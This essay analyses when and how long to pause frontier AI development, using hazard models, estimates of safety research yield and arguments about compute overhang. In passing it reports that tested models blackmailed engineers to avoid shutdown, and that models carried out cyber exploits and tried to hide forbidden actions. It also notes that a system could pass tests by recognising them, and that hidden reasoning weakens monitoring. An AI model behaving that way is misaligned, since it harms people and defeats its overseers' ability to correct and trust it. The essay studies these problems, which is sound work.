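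Uncertainty about the starting hazard can partly justify a fixed per-year estimate. If someone gives even odds to cumulative hazards of 5 and 0.5, the first three extra years reduce the risk by an average of about 20, 23 and 15 percentage points. This is much closer to a straight line than either case alone, because most of the reduction comes in the later years if the hazard is 5 but in the first year if it is 0.5.

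Yudkowsky described a bleaker S-shaped curve in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. An investor in a drone company hopes that advising its careless founder could raise the chance of secure software from 0 to 10 percent. A security expert answers that success often follows a logistic curve, with distances "measured in multiplicative odds, not additive percentage points". Very tactful advice might improve the odds fivefold, from 1:1,000,000 to 1:200,000, but the chance would still round to 0.0 percent. A project that starts at 15 percent is on a steeper part of the curve, so it can make sense to look for ways to reach 30 or 80 percent.

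The logistic curve and Gan's curve nearly agree when the risk is moderate. In Gan's scenario, the first year of research raises the chance of success from 25 to 61 percent, which multiplies the odds by 4.7, close to the fivefold gain in the dialogue. The curves differ greatly when success is very unlikely. If the chance starts at one in a million, multiplying the odds by 4.7 each year raises it to about five in a million after one year and takes about nine years to bring it above 50 percent. On Gan's curve, the chance reaches 0.7 percent after one year, 17 percent after two and 54 percent after three.

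The gap comes from the assumption that knowledge reduces every danger by the same proportion. That may be true for a laboratory that can solve all its problems with the same methods, such as better tests and better ways of inspecting a model. But Yudkowsky's founder lacks a way of thinking that the project needs, and the expert doubts that the founder can learn it from advice. If AI companies resemble that founder, the first years of a delay would probably achieve far less than Gan's numbers imply.

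### When research produces nothing

If m is zero, the formula for a pause reduces to d × w, so each month adds the hazard of standing still with no offsetting reduction in risk. At the start of Gan's scenario, a year of such a pause would raise the risk only from 75 to 75.7 percent. The risk may fall slightly instead if growing computing power lets the laboratory move faster afterwards.

Waiting adds so little risk at that point that research doesn't have to be very productive to justify it. The pause breaks even when m equals w/A, or 0.0017, meaning that each month of research removes 0.17 percent of later hazard, about a fiftieth of the fitted yield. This threshold rises as pausing with the existing models becomes more dangerous, and in the last two months of the takeoff period it exceeds even the fitted yield.

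Slowing down without stopping adds more exposure, because the laboratory spends longer at every level, including the most dangerous ones. Gan calculates the effect for a version of the AI Futures Project's compute floors, which reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety. In this version, capability research gets 7.7 percent of the computing power instead of 50 percent. Research speed is proportional to the square root of computing power, so progress is about 2.5 times slower for a model of the same ability. Computing power keeps growing, which makes up some of the loss, and the takeoff period lasts 30 months instead of 18.

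If safety research produces no knowledge, the floors raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, from 75 to about 80 percent. Only the state hazard changes, since the laboratory climbs through the same levels either way. The takeoff period lasts two thirds longer, but state hazard grows by only about a third, because most of the extra time falls at the early, safer levels. The rule that companies may use only older models for AI research adds 16.8 points, because it slows progress most near the end, when each additional month is most dangerous. A rule that moves computing power from customers to safety without affecting capability research does not change the risk in this case.

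The results for the floors swing widely as research becomes more productive:

| Safety yield, relative to the fitted one | Change in risk from the compute floors, in points |
|---|---|
| 0 | +5.4 |
| 1/100 | +4.6 |
| 1/4 | -15.3 |
| 1/2 | -34.7 |
| 1 | -58.6 |
| 1.5 | -68.1 |

Each row starts from a 75 percent risk at full speed. The floors also raise the safety share from 5 to 25 percent, so the larger reductions come from faster learning as well as extra time. Raising the yield from a quarter to half of its fitted value more than doubles the reduction, but doubling it again does not.

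On these assumptions, a person who believes that safety research achieves nothing has no reason to want AI companies to move more slowly through the same series of models. This is a respectable argument for acceleration, but it depends on safety research achieving almost nothing, so it doesn't support people who want to go faster because they think the research is going well.

### How productive safety research is

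Gan writes that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. A companion paper by Gan, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), uses the same yield and also fits it to a risk judgment, so it is no independent support. If one leaves out the small exposure during the pause, the fitted value is just

ln(1.386/0.511)/12 = 0.083,

which is arithmetic on two guessed probabilities and an assumed length of pause. When Gan doubles the takeoff period to 36 months, the yield barely moves, from 8.3 percent to 8.1, because the three inputs stay the same.

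The estimate of 8.3 percent a month is probably too high, because part of the fall from 75 to 40 percent comes from safeguards rather than extra time. Companies under a risk limit would also withdraw misaligned models, choose safer but more expensive designs, and pay for closer monitoring. If such safeguards account for half of the fall in hazard, a month of research reduces the hazard by only about 3.3 percent.

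The post gives no length for the slower takeoff period either. It puts the average risk under the limit at roughly 1 percent per company per month. At that rate, the combined risk from three companies reaches 40 percent in about 17 months, which is no longer than the takeoff period at full speed. The 1 percent figure may be a loose approximation, since a 30-month period would need an average nearer 0.6 percent. But if the group assumed little extra time, the fall to 40 percent doesn't show how much a month of research helps.

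Older guesses are far lower. In Beckstead's illustration, twenty years of research halved the risk from AI, a yield of about 0.3 percent a month. McAleese's one percentage point a year, from a starting risk of 50 percent, comes to between 0.2 and 0.3 percent a month. Both had in mind human researchers working for decades before advanced AI arrived. During the takeoff period, AI systems could do much of the research themselves, on models that resemble the dangerous ones, so a higher yield is plausible. Gan cites Dario Amodei's view that current models have greatly raised the productivity of safety research within a few years. Amodei heads Anthropic, an AI company, so he may not be impartial, and the argument doesn't establish how much higher the yield would be.

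*AI 2040*, a longer plan from the AI Futures Project, offers a rough check. In it, governments delay superintelligence by ten years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks that loss of control is more likely than not under present race conditions, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' summary of a podcast interview. If that risk is 75 percent, a steady yield of 8.3 percent a month would cut it to less than one in 20,000 over the ten years, which is hard to believe. If the delay instead cut the risk to 15 percent, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the average yield would be only 1.8 percent a month.

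That average could come from research that is slow throughout, or from fast research that leaves some of the danger untouched, such as the chance that a government breaks the agreement. Both cases start at the same risk and reach nearly the same risk after ten years, but they differ greatly in the first few years. With a steady yield of 1.8 percent, each of the first three years saves about 8 points, and a per-year estimate works well. If research instead removes hazard at Gan's rate down to a floor of 15 percent, the first three years save about 30, 18 and 8 points.

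Here is what the 12-month pause at the start of Gan's scenario achieves with each of these yields:

| Basis for the yield | Later hazard removed per month | Risk after the pause |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0 | 75.7% |
| Beckstead's and McAleese's guesses | about 0.3% | 74.5% |
| Supposed fall from 75 to 15 percent over ten years | 1.8% | 68.2% |
| Safeguards account for half the fall | 3.3% | 61.3% |
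| Gan's fit | 8.3% | 40.0% |

The pause therefore saves between half a point and 35 points, depending on a number that people have only guessed. Gan also assumes that what researchers learn from early models protects fully against later ones. If half of that knowledge no longer applies by the end of the takeoff period, a year's pause that shifts the freed computing power to safety research saves 44 points instead of 60.

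Uncertainty about the yield, unlike uncertainty about the starting risk, makes later years look less valuable. Suppose research is equally likely to do nothing or to work at twice the fitted rate. The average yield is the same as Gan's, but from a starting risk of 75 percent, three successive years reduce the risk by an average of 29, 7 and 1 percentage points, compared with 36, 23 and 10 when the yield is known. Later years add little because the first year removes most of the danger if research works that well, and no year helps if it doesn't work.

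## Why the date of a slowdown matters

Even productive research is worth more at some times than others. The AI Futures Project expects late months to be worth more than early ones, but Gan starts from the group's own example and gets the opposite result. Who is right depends on how dangerous it is to pause with a strong model, how much safety research improves as models do, and how long the results of that research stay useful.

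### The value of a month in Gan's scenario

The net benefit of a month of pause is mA - w, where m is the learning per month, A is the hazard still ahead and w is the monthly hazard during the pause. All three can change during the takeoff. The table applies Gan's equations to six starting dates. The last column is for a 12-month pause in which the laboratory moves its research computing power to safety work, then resumes at its original pace.

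| Start (month) | A | w | Value of a month, usual safety research | Value of a month, research computing power moved to safety | Effect of a year's pause on risk, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 0.255 | -60.2 |
| 6 | 1.34 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 0.245 | -55.9 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 0.211 | -43.8 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 0.143 | -24.8 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.088 | -0.009 | 0.082 | -12.1 |
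| 17 | 0.66 | 0.183 | -0.126 | -0.060 | +6.3 |

The value turns negative at month 15.9 with the usual amount of safety research, at month 16.7 if the research computing power moves to safety, and at month 14.8 if all computing power goes to customers.

By month 15 the value of an ordinary month has fallen by 0.078. Most of that decline, 0.049, comes from the growing danger of the model that the laboratory already has. Standing still is almost eighty times as dangerous at month 17 as at the start. The other 0.029 comes from the shrinking hazard ahead, since new knowledge can't protect anyone from steps the laboratory has already taken.

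So a year of delay can lower the risk by 60 percentage points or raise it by 6, depending on when it starts, even if the yield and the starting risk stay the same. Half of the change between those two figures occurs in the last three months. The figures are forecasts from the start of the takeoff period, so they include the chance that disaster strikes before the pause begins. A laboratory that reaches month 16 safely has more to gain than the table shows, because a year's pause would cut its remaining risk from 60 percent to about 40.

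The steep drop depends on the scenario's assumptions that three quarters of the hazard comes after capability passes the halfway mark, at month 15.1 of 18, and that half of all hazard is state hazard. If all the hazard were step hazard, w would be zero and no pause could add risk, however late.

Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because AI that is still under control by then can help to align its successors. If the danger continues, knowledge gained late can reduce much more risk. This especially affects the rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, because the rule causes most of its delay near the end. At the fitted yield, a version of the rule that uses a year of delay lowers the risk by 6.8 points if the danger ends with the takeoff period, and by 29.8 points if state hazard continues afterward and fades only as research goes on.

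### When waiting pays

There are two reasons to save a pause for later. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, and knowledge gained from early models may lose some of its value as models change. Gan compares the four combinations for the same 12-month pause, with research computing power moved to safety:

| Safety yield by the end | Knowledge that survives the whole takeoff period | Best start (month) | Points saved by starting at once | Points saved by starting at the best date |
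|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0.0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Tripled | All | 0.0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

A rising yield doesn't by itself change the best date for a slowdown, partly because the increase comes so late. The yield grows with capability, which grows slowly for most of the period, so by month 12 the yield is only 38 percent above its initial value. A year of concentrated research at the start also removes 89 percent of the later hazard, which leaves little hazard for better research to remove.

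When knowledge fades as well, the two effects multiply. By month 9.2 the yield has risen by 22 percent, and less development remains in which new knowledge can fade. A pause at the start would leave the final model with 33 percent of the hazard it would otherwise have, while a pause at month 9.2 would leave it with 21 percent. Pausing later means the laboratory goes without the extra protection for the first nine months, but those months are fairly safe.

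Even so, waiting gains only 3.1 points, and waiting too long loses far more. A pause that starts at month 13.5 saves 43.2 points, already less than an immediate pause, and by the same formulas a pause that starts at month 15 saves about 35. A real laboratory won't know which month it is in. If it aims for month 9 but starts six months late, it does much worse than if it had paused immediately. A longer takeoff makes waiting somewhat more attractive. If takeoff lasts 36 months and both conditions hold, the best start is month 26.1, which saves 50.0 points, compared with 43.8 for an immediate pause.

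The best date also depends on how long the pause lasts. According to the same equations, if the yield triples and all knowledge survives, a year's pause is best at the start, but a pause of a few weeks is worth about a tenth more at month 12 than at month 0. The long pause removes most of the hazard whenever it comes, so it does the most good if it comes before any of the danger. The short pause leaves most of the hazard in place, so how much the laboratory can learn each week matters more. People who expect to get only a few weeks therefore have more reason to wait before using them.

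A limit on risk can also force a pause to start later. Suppose the government forbids a monthly hazard above 0.15, in the case where the yield triples and half the knowledge fades. A year's pause that begins before month 13.5 produces too little knowledge to keep the last models under the limit. If it begins after month 15.8, the laboratory has already broken the limit. The best start date that complies is month 13.5, although an earlier pause would prevent more catastrophes.

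### Bostrom's phases

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes a stronger case for a late pause. He separates the date when someone could deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the date when someone does. AGI is roughly AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work.

Phase 1 is the time before AGI exists. Researchers can study weaker systems and develop theory, but they don't know which design AGI will use, so safety improves at a moderate rate. Phase 2 begins when developers have a system they could deploy. Researchers can now test that system under controlled conditions, adjust it and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". It lasts for weeks or months (Phase 2a). Progress then slows but remains fast for about a year (2b). Once the easier problems have been solved, progress returns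 to roughly the Phase 1 rate for several years (2c), and after that it is very slow (2d).

The risk of catastrophe at launch is

p(t) = p₀ × e^(-R(t)),

where p₀ is the risk of launching today and R(t) adds up the rate of safety progress in each phase times the time spent there. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AGI is five years away and that launching today would carry a 50 percent risk:

| Phase | Length | Share of risk removed per year | Risk at the end | Points saved per month |
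|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 10% | 29.5% | 0.34 |
| 2a | 3 months | 90% | 16.6% | 4.3 |
| 2b | 1 year | 40% | 10.0% | 0.55 |
| 2c | 3 years | 10% | 7.3% | 0.07 |

With these numbers, a month of delay in the burst is worth about as much as a year before AGI, or almost five years in phase 2c. Anyone who can delay AI by only a few months should do it in phase 2a. A per-year estimate averaged over the whole period would be far too low for the burst and far too high for the years after it.

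Bostrom also wants to go faster in Phase 1, and sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The burst alone doesn't justify going faster in Phase 1. If developers in the example could skip Phase 1 and then paused through 2a and 2b, they would launch after 15 months at a risk of 16.9 percent, instead of after six and a quarter years at 10 percent. Bostrom often accepts this kind of added risk because he counts the people who would die of other causes during the wait. Someone who cared only about avoiding a catastrophe from AI would choose both a slow Phase 1 and the pause.

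A late pause also lets developers test the system and use the results to decide how long to wait. In one version of Bostrom's model, the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, with an average of 50. Developers run a new test each time their safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Leaving aside the fall in risk between tests, one pass lowers the average to about 20 percent and one failure raises it to about 80. The best policy is to launch fairly soon after repeated passes and to keep working after failures. But the tests are informative only because dangerous systems usually fail them, and a dangerous system that could recognise a test and behave well for its duration would pass.

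### Why the two models disagree

Both models weigh the benefit of learning against the harm of waiting, but the danger comes at different times. In Bostrom's model, the catastrophe comes at launch. If developers hold back a finished system, they still face all of the launch risk, and waiting adds only the background death risk, which Bostrom sets at 1 in 40 a year, or 0.002 a month. In Gan's model, the hazard accrues throughout, so by month 17 much of it has passed, and waiting then carries a hazard of 0.18 a month.

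This changes how much the research has to achieve. At month 17, each month of research would have to remove 24 percent of the later hazard to justify a pause. In the illustration above, with a launch risk of 29.5 percent, it would have to remove only about 0.6 percent. Bostrom considers whether systems close to AGI might make the world more dangerous before launch, and finds that a doubled death rate shortens the best pause only modestly. But the hazard of standing still at month 17 is more than forty times that doubled rate.

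Gan and Bostrom disagree partly about what a pause is. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory stops training stronger models but keeps serving customers with its current one. In Bostrom's, developers have a system ready but withhold it from general use. A laboratory could move from Gan's scenario towards Bostrom's by withdrawing its strongest model from customers and restricting what that model can access, so the value of a late pause depends heavily on containment.

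Recent experience suggests that this is hard. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), an account of work at Anthropic, notes that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. One incident the team helped investigate happened during cyber testing with the UK's AI Security Institute. An AI model still in testing can evidently do harm, so w is higher before launch than in Bostrom's main model. But these incidents were nothing like a catastrophe, and they don't show that w is anywhere near 0.18 a month.

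Bostrom and Gan also differ on how long a pause should last. Bostrom usually recommends months or a few years, because later research achieves little and the deaths continue. Gan proves that for a given starting date and a fixed limit on delay, the lowest risk always comes from either no pause or the longest one allowed. The danger of waiting falls as knowledge builds up, so once lengthening the pause starts to reduce total risk, lengthening it further keeps reducing it. This result holds only if research doesn't slow down during the pause, and Bostrom expects that it will.

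### Whether safety knowledge lasts

Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models is a good example of a method that stopped being enough. It consisted almost entirely of chat conversations. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), this had worked for models that people mostly chatted with, but it did not work well for models that act on their own with software tools. In fictional tests, such models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

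Training Claude on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced its misbehaviour on the tests, but not on separate audits, which cover other situations. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave, its rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. The rate fell to about 3 percent when the examples also included good ethical reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than later Claude models in situations far from its training examples.

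Other training carried over much better. In one data set, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on about 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of this material improved the test results as much as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test, and the resulting model also did best on the wider audit. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents can even determine which values a model takes from identical later training.

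How much knowledge survives therefore depends on what researchers learned. A fix for one behaviour may help little in the next situation, while a method for teaching principles may remain useful. However, these experiments mostly measure transfer between situations within one model, whereas Gan's comparison depends on transfer from weaker models to stronger ones. Claude 4 also gives some support to Bostrom's burst. Claude 4 was the first Claude family that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training, and the assessment exposed problems that the company then fixed in later models.

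Seven months later, Lindsey was less encouraging, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Monitoring may also be becoming less useful. Developers now catch many problems by reading what a model writes while it reasons, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Meanwhile, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has moved from a long-term effort to understand them fully towards work that should help within 6 to 18 months.

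Success with present models may be weak evidence about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger judged most current language models to be fairly well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. One reason, according to *Returning to ARC*, an essay on approaches to AI safety, is that methods for monitoring and controlling AI probably stop working once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, and many methods may fail together before AI is broadly superhuman.

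If that is right, a steady loss of half the knowledge describes the danger poorly. Suppose knowledge from early models is equally likely to keep all its value or lose all of it before the dangerous months. On average half survives, as in Gan's third case, but a year's pause at the start saves about 30 points on average instead of 44. The first half of the knowledge provides most of the benefit, so having twice as much in one case doesn't make up for having none in the other.

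### AI systems as safety researchers

The case for waiting also depends on research speeding up. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI can already do some of that research. They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each one a known failure to reduce, such as deception or flattery. Each automated researcher searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a model for about half an hour on one chip, and used the scores on safety benchmarks to improve the next attempt.

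Across ten failures, the best automated methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the automated systems human ideas to start from did not improve their results. The fixes also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one in the experiments, which is direct evidence that some safety knowledge still applies to larger models. But that is a modest increase, and a larger model of the same kind may resemble the original far more than a new generation would.

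Chen and colleagues chose problems that a benchmark can score. On harder problems, such as supervising a system on work that people can't check, an automated researcher's errors could go unnoticed. Their comparison also doesn't measure how much faster safety research as a whole becomes. If AI made half of the work ten times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go only 1.8 times as fast. To triple the yield, AI would have to speed up at least two thirds of the work, even if that part then took no time.

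## How much of a pause survives catch-up

A laboratory can progress faster after a pause than before it, if it is free to use all its resources again. During the pause, chipmakers keep delivering chips, researchers elsewhere find better algorithms, and investors may become willing to spend more. The unused capacity that builds up, chiefly computing power, is called an overhang. The calculations so far mostly assume instead that the laboratory returns at its old pace, so that a year's pause delays everything after it by a year.

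The nominal delay is how long a pause lasts, and the effective delay is how much later the dangerous capability arrives because of it. A per-year estimate is ambiguous unless its user specifies which delay the years refer to.

### A year's pause and a five-month delay

Gan calculates the effective delay for the 18-month takeoff period used in the earlier sections. The laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, whether or not the laboratory is doing research. Research speed grows only with the square root of computing power, so if research always gets half of the computing power, research capacity doubles every 12 months. Better models also speed up research, but that gain depends on how capable the models are, not the date, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

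The research done by month t is then proportional to 2^(t/12) - 1. At full speed, the takeoff period requires 2^1.5 - 1, or 1.83 units. A laboratory that pauses for the first 12 months returns with twice its original capacity and finishes after a further u months, where

2 × (2^(u/12) - 1) = 1.83.

This gives u = 11.2. The laboratory finishes at month 23.2 instead of month 18, so a nominal delay of 12 months produces an effective delay of 5.2 months.

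For a pause of d months that begins at month z, the completion date T follows from

2^(T/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(z/12) × (2^(d/12) - 1).

The last term is the research that the laboratory missed during the pause and has to make up. These are the effective delays in months:

| Length of pause | Begins at month 0 | Begins at month 10 | Begins at month 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
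| 12 months | 5.2 | 8.5 | 10.6 |
| 24 months | 12.5 | 18.4 | 21.8 |

A late pause delays completion by more than an early pause of the same length, because the laboratory has less time left to catch up. If r months of full-speed work remain, a short pause delays completion by 2^(-r/12) of its length, which is about a third at the start of the takeoff period and 94 percent a month before the end. Longer pauses also delay completion by a larger share of their length. At the start, the first year of a pause delays completion by 5.2 months and the second year adds another 7.3 months.

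The effective delay is also longer for capabilities that were due sooner. After a year's pause at the start, the next model arrives 12 months late, a capability due in month 6 arrives 9.3 months late, and the halfway mark arrives 6 months late. The pause therefore gives rivals a full year to catch up with the laboratory, even though it delays the final model by less than six months.

These figures depend on how fast computing power grows, and recent data suggest several possible rates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. The record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, and the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according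 to Epoch AI. None of these is the growth of one laboratory's research computing, but they give a plausible range. The table applies Gan's method to each rate, for a 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month takeoff period:

| Growth of the laboratory's computing power | Effective delay in months |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Doubles every 9 months, like new AI capacity | 6.7 |
| Doubles every 7 months, like the largest data centre | 5.8 |
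| Doubles every 6 months, as Gan assumes | 5.2 |
| Grows fivefold a year, like training runs | 4.7 |

At any of these growth rates, the laboratory recovers between 44 and 61 percent of the time lost to the pause. The length of the takeoff period matters more. If it lasts 36 months at full speed, a year's pause at the start delays completion by only two months.

The formula works poorly for very long pauses. If computing power doubled every six months for ten years, the laboratory would have a million times its original amount and would finish the takeoff period in about a day. No chip industry could sustain that growth, and training and testing take time however many chips are available.

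### What a faster return does to the risk

Gan finds that a pause can lower the risk even if researchers learn nothing from it. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 of hazard while the laboratory waits with its fairly safe early model. The laboratory then moves through every later level faster, which cuts state hazard by 0.201. It crosses the upper half of the capability range, where three quarters of the danger lies, in 2.1 months instead of 2.9. Overall, the risk falls by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 to about 70 percent.

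A pause that begins too late has no benefit. The reduction in risk after the pause depends little on the starting date, but the risk during the pause is higher the more capable the laboratory's existing model is. The two are equal for a year-long pause that starts at month 12.8, and starting one later raises the overall risk. With a 36-month takeoff period, an early pause lowers the risk by 2.3 points.

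This is an odd argument for a pause, since all of the benefit comes from the rapid catch-up afterwards. The argument fails if hazard is convex in speed. If the step hazard rate grows with the square of speed and the full-speed risk is still 75 percent, Gan's equations imply that the same early pause would raise the risk by about 2.7 percentage points. Anyone who fears a pause because of the jump that follows is in effect assuming either that hazard is convex in some such way or that the pause leaves less time for safety research.

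The lost research time matters more if the research is effective. At Gan's fitted safety yield, a year's pause at the start leaves a risk of 52 percent if the laboratory returns to research with half of its larger computing power, compared with 40 percent if it resumes at its old pace, because catch-up brings it to its most dangerous models after fewer months of safety work. The pause keeps 44 percent of its nominal length but about two thirds of its effect on risk, because researchers keep what they learned during it. Catch-up adds less risk if the freed computing power goes to safety research, with about 20 percent remaining with catch-up and 15 percent without.

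### Would AI development catch up?

Gan assumes that the laboratory's computing power grows on schedule, so the laboratory catches up after a pause. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A central dispute that year was whether a real industry would also catch up.

Opponents of a pause argued that it would turn gradual progress into a dangerous jump. They thought governments would probably stop work on AI software but leave chipmakers alone, because chips have many other uses. The computing power a given sum buys had been doubling every two and a half years, so after a ten-year pause AI developers would get 16 times as much for the same money. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, capabilities could leap. Developers would lose the chance to correct each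 system before building a slightly stronger one, and the opponents saw that process as the main way of making AI safe. Lifting the pause gradually would help, but they doubted that politicians would manage it.

New capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, now more because companies buy more chips than because the chips are better. At that rate it grows 16-fold in about three years, so an overhang could build up much faster than the opponents expected. But a pause would also affect the buildup more, because companies buy chips in the hope of selling better AI, and a pause weakens that hope.

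In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for past overhangs. An overhang should appear as steady progress, then a halt with an outside cause, then rapid growth back to the old trend because some important input had kept improving. Heninger examined several hundred graphs, from a database of 135 technology series and from 21 case studies of sudden progress, and found no good example.

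The land speed record is the closest example of progress catching up after an outside interruption. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War drew industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and once private buyers could get them, the record rose extremely fast for two years. It did not quite reach the old trend before halting again. Optical cables fit the pattern of catch-up better, but their halt had a technical cause. Most new generations of cable needed one major change, while the fourth needed three at once, so it came late and brought a larger improvement.

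Heninger also considered technologies that governments had restricted. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which suggests that alcohol did not suddenly become much cheaper. Biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and a year later replaced the halt with guidelines that were still stricter than the rules before it. Even enthusiasts for deregulating nuclear power hope that construction will become about ten times cheaper, whereas continuing the 1960s trend would make it a million times cheaper.

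Heninger suggested several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, who may not return. And if the banned technology accounts for much of the demand for its key input, that input improves more slowly during the ban. Heninger concluded that AI progress after a pause would more likely resume at its old rate or a slower one.

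The search is better evidence about how pauses end than about what happens when one ends suddenly. Most of the cases did not combine a complete lifting of restrictions with rapid improvement in a vital input. Land speed records came closest to meeting both conditions, and they did show a burst of growth. A reader on the AI Impacts blog also objected that many technologies are held back by a lack of research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be held back mainly by a lack of computing power, which gets cheaper during a pause.

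Another reply offered a counterexample from naval history. The treaty that followed the Washington Naval Conference nearly ended battleship construction between the world wars, while aircraft kept improving. After the treaty lapsed, the United States built ten battleships and 141 aircraft carriers, most of them small, in a few years. Heninger found an apparent overhang for the American navy and perhaps for the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. Some of the tonnage figures were also wrong by a factor of ten. The war is enough to explain the American buildup, because a country fighting Japan in the Pacific would have built many ships with or without an earlier treaty. The case does show how a pause might end. If governments abandon one because of a conflict, they are likely to put all their effort into the forbidden technology at once.

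In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman broke the dispute into separate questions. An overhang leads to a jump only if companies can catch up and the limit either ends suddenly or is evaded. A pause causes no lasting delay if companies return to the path they would have been on, and delays everything by its full length if they resume at the old rate. Stein-Perlman expected the truth to lie somewhere between these two cases, and Gan's figure of 5.2 months out of 12 does fall between them.

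Stein-Perlman also thought that feedback loops make full catch-up unlikely. A very large training run goes better if the company has already done one a tenth of the size. New models bring in revenue, investment and skilled staff, and they help with research. Of these effects, Gan's model includes only the help with research, because the paused laboratory has to work with its old models when it returns. If a pause halved the growth rate of computing power until the laboratory resumed, the effective delay would be 8.4 months instead of 5.2, and if growth stopped altogether, the delay would be the full 12.

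The effective delay therefore depends on how a pause affects revenue. If companies spend the pause using all their computing power to serve customers, they keep earning money and have a reason to keep buying chips. The AI Futures Project, which proposed such a pause, warns that companies could also stockpile training data and find ways to run models more cheaply. The pause that costs companies least is therefore also the one whose delay they can most easily make up afterwards. A ban that emptied their data centres would delay AI for longer but be much harder to get adopted.

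### Spending early to leave less for later

Fear of overhangs also led to an argument against slowing down at all. If companies spend as much as they can on training now, they will have no unused money or chips for a sudden jump later. The slow improvement of hardware would then limit progress near dangerous levels of capability.

Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, showed that this argument assumes transformative AI will arrive after the ramp-up in spending is over. During the ramp-up, training runs grow both because chips improve and because companies become willing to pay more. Once the leading company has reached the most it will spend, growth comes almost entirely from better chips, so faster spending now makes those later stages slower. If transformative AI arrives during the ramp-up, faster spending mainly makes it arrive sooner, with plenty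 of room left to increase spending further.

Gloor also thought slowing down too late was a worse mistake than slowing down too early, because it could be impossible to put right, while starting early may waste some effort. Researchers can't wait for the most useful moment and then hold AI progress there, because algorithms keep improving even under a perfect limit on training runs.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a post from the same debate, gives another reason to doubt the case for early spending. In its model, capability depends on money, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, and explosive progress begins at a fixed level of capability. A company that reaches that level by spending more therefore has less efficient software, with easy improvements still to make. It also has a larger computer, so it can run more copies of its new AI as researchers.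 When early spending grows three times as fast, the top speed of the later explosion roughly doubles, though the parameters are largely invented and only the direction of the effect is informative. A pause on software research has the same effect in the model, because it too leaves easy improvements for later.

A commenter on the post pointed out that the model treats the room for extra spending as fixed, although it was doubling every couple of years as the world produced more AI chips. Companies that used up that room early would leave it less time to grow. The correction is fair, but Gloor's condition still applies: early spending helps only if the room runs out before the dangerous capability arrives.

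The room to raise spending quickly may be running out. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. These companies can borrow, but they can't raise spending many times over as they could in 2023. Training runs also can't keep growing fivefold a year for long while new capacity grows 2.5-fold, because they would need an ever larger share of the chips. So a pause today would probably build up less unused willingness to spend than a pause in 2023 would have, and chips and algorithms would make up more of the overhang.

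This doesn't help the argument for speeding up. If companies are already near their limits, they have little extra spending left to bring forward. And the AI Futures Project's researchers give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for the start of the takeoff period, so takeoff could easily start before the ramp-up is over.

### Designs that keep more of the delay

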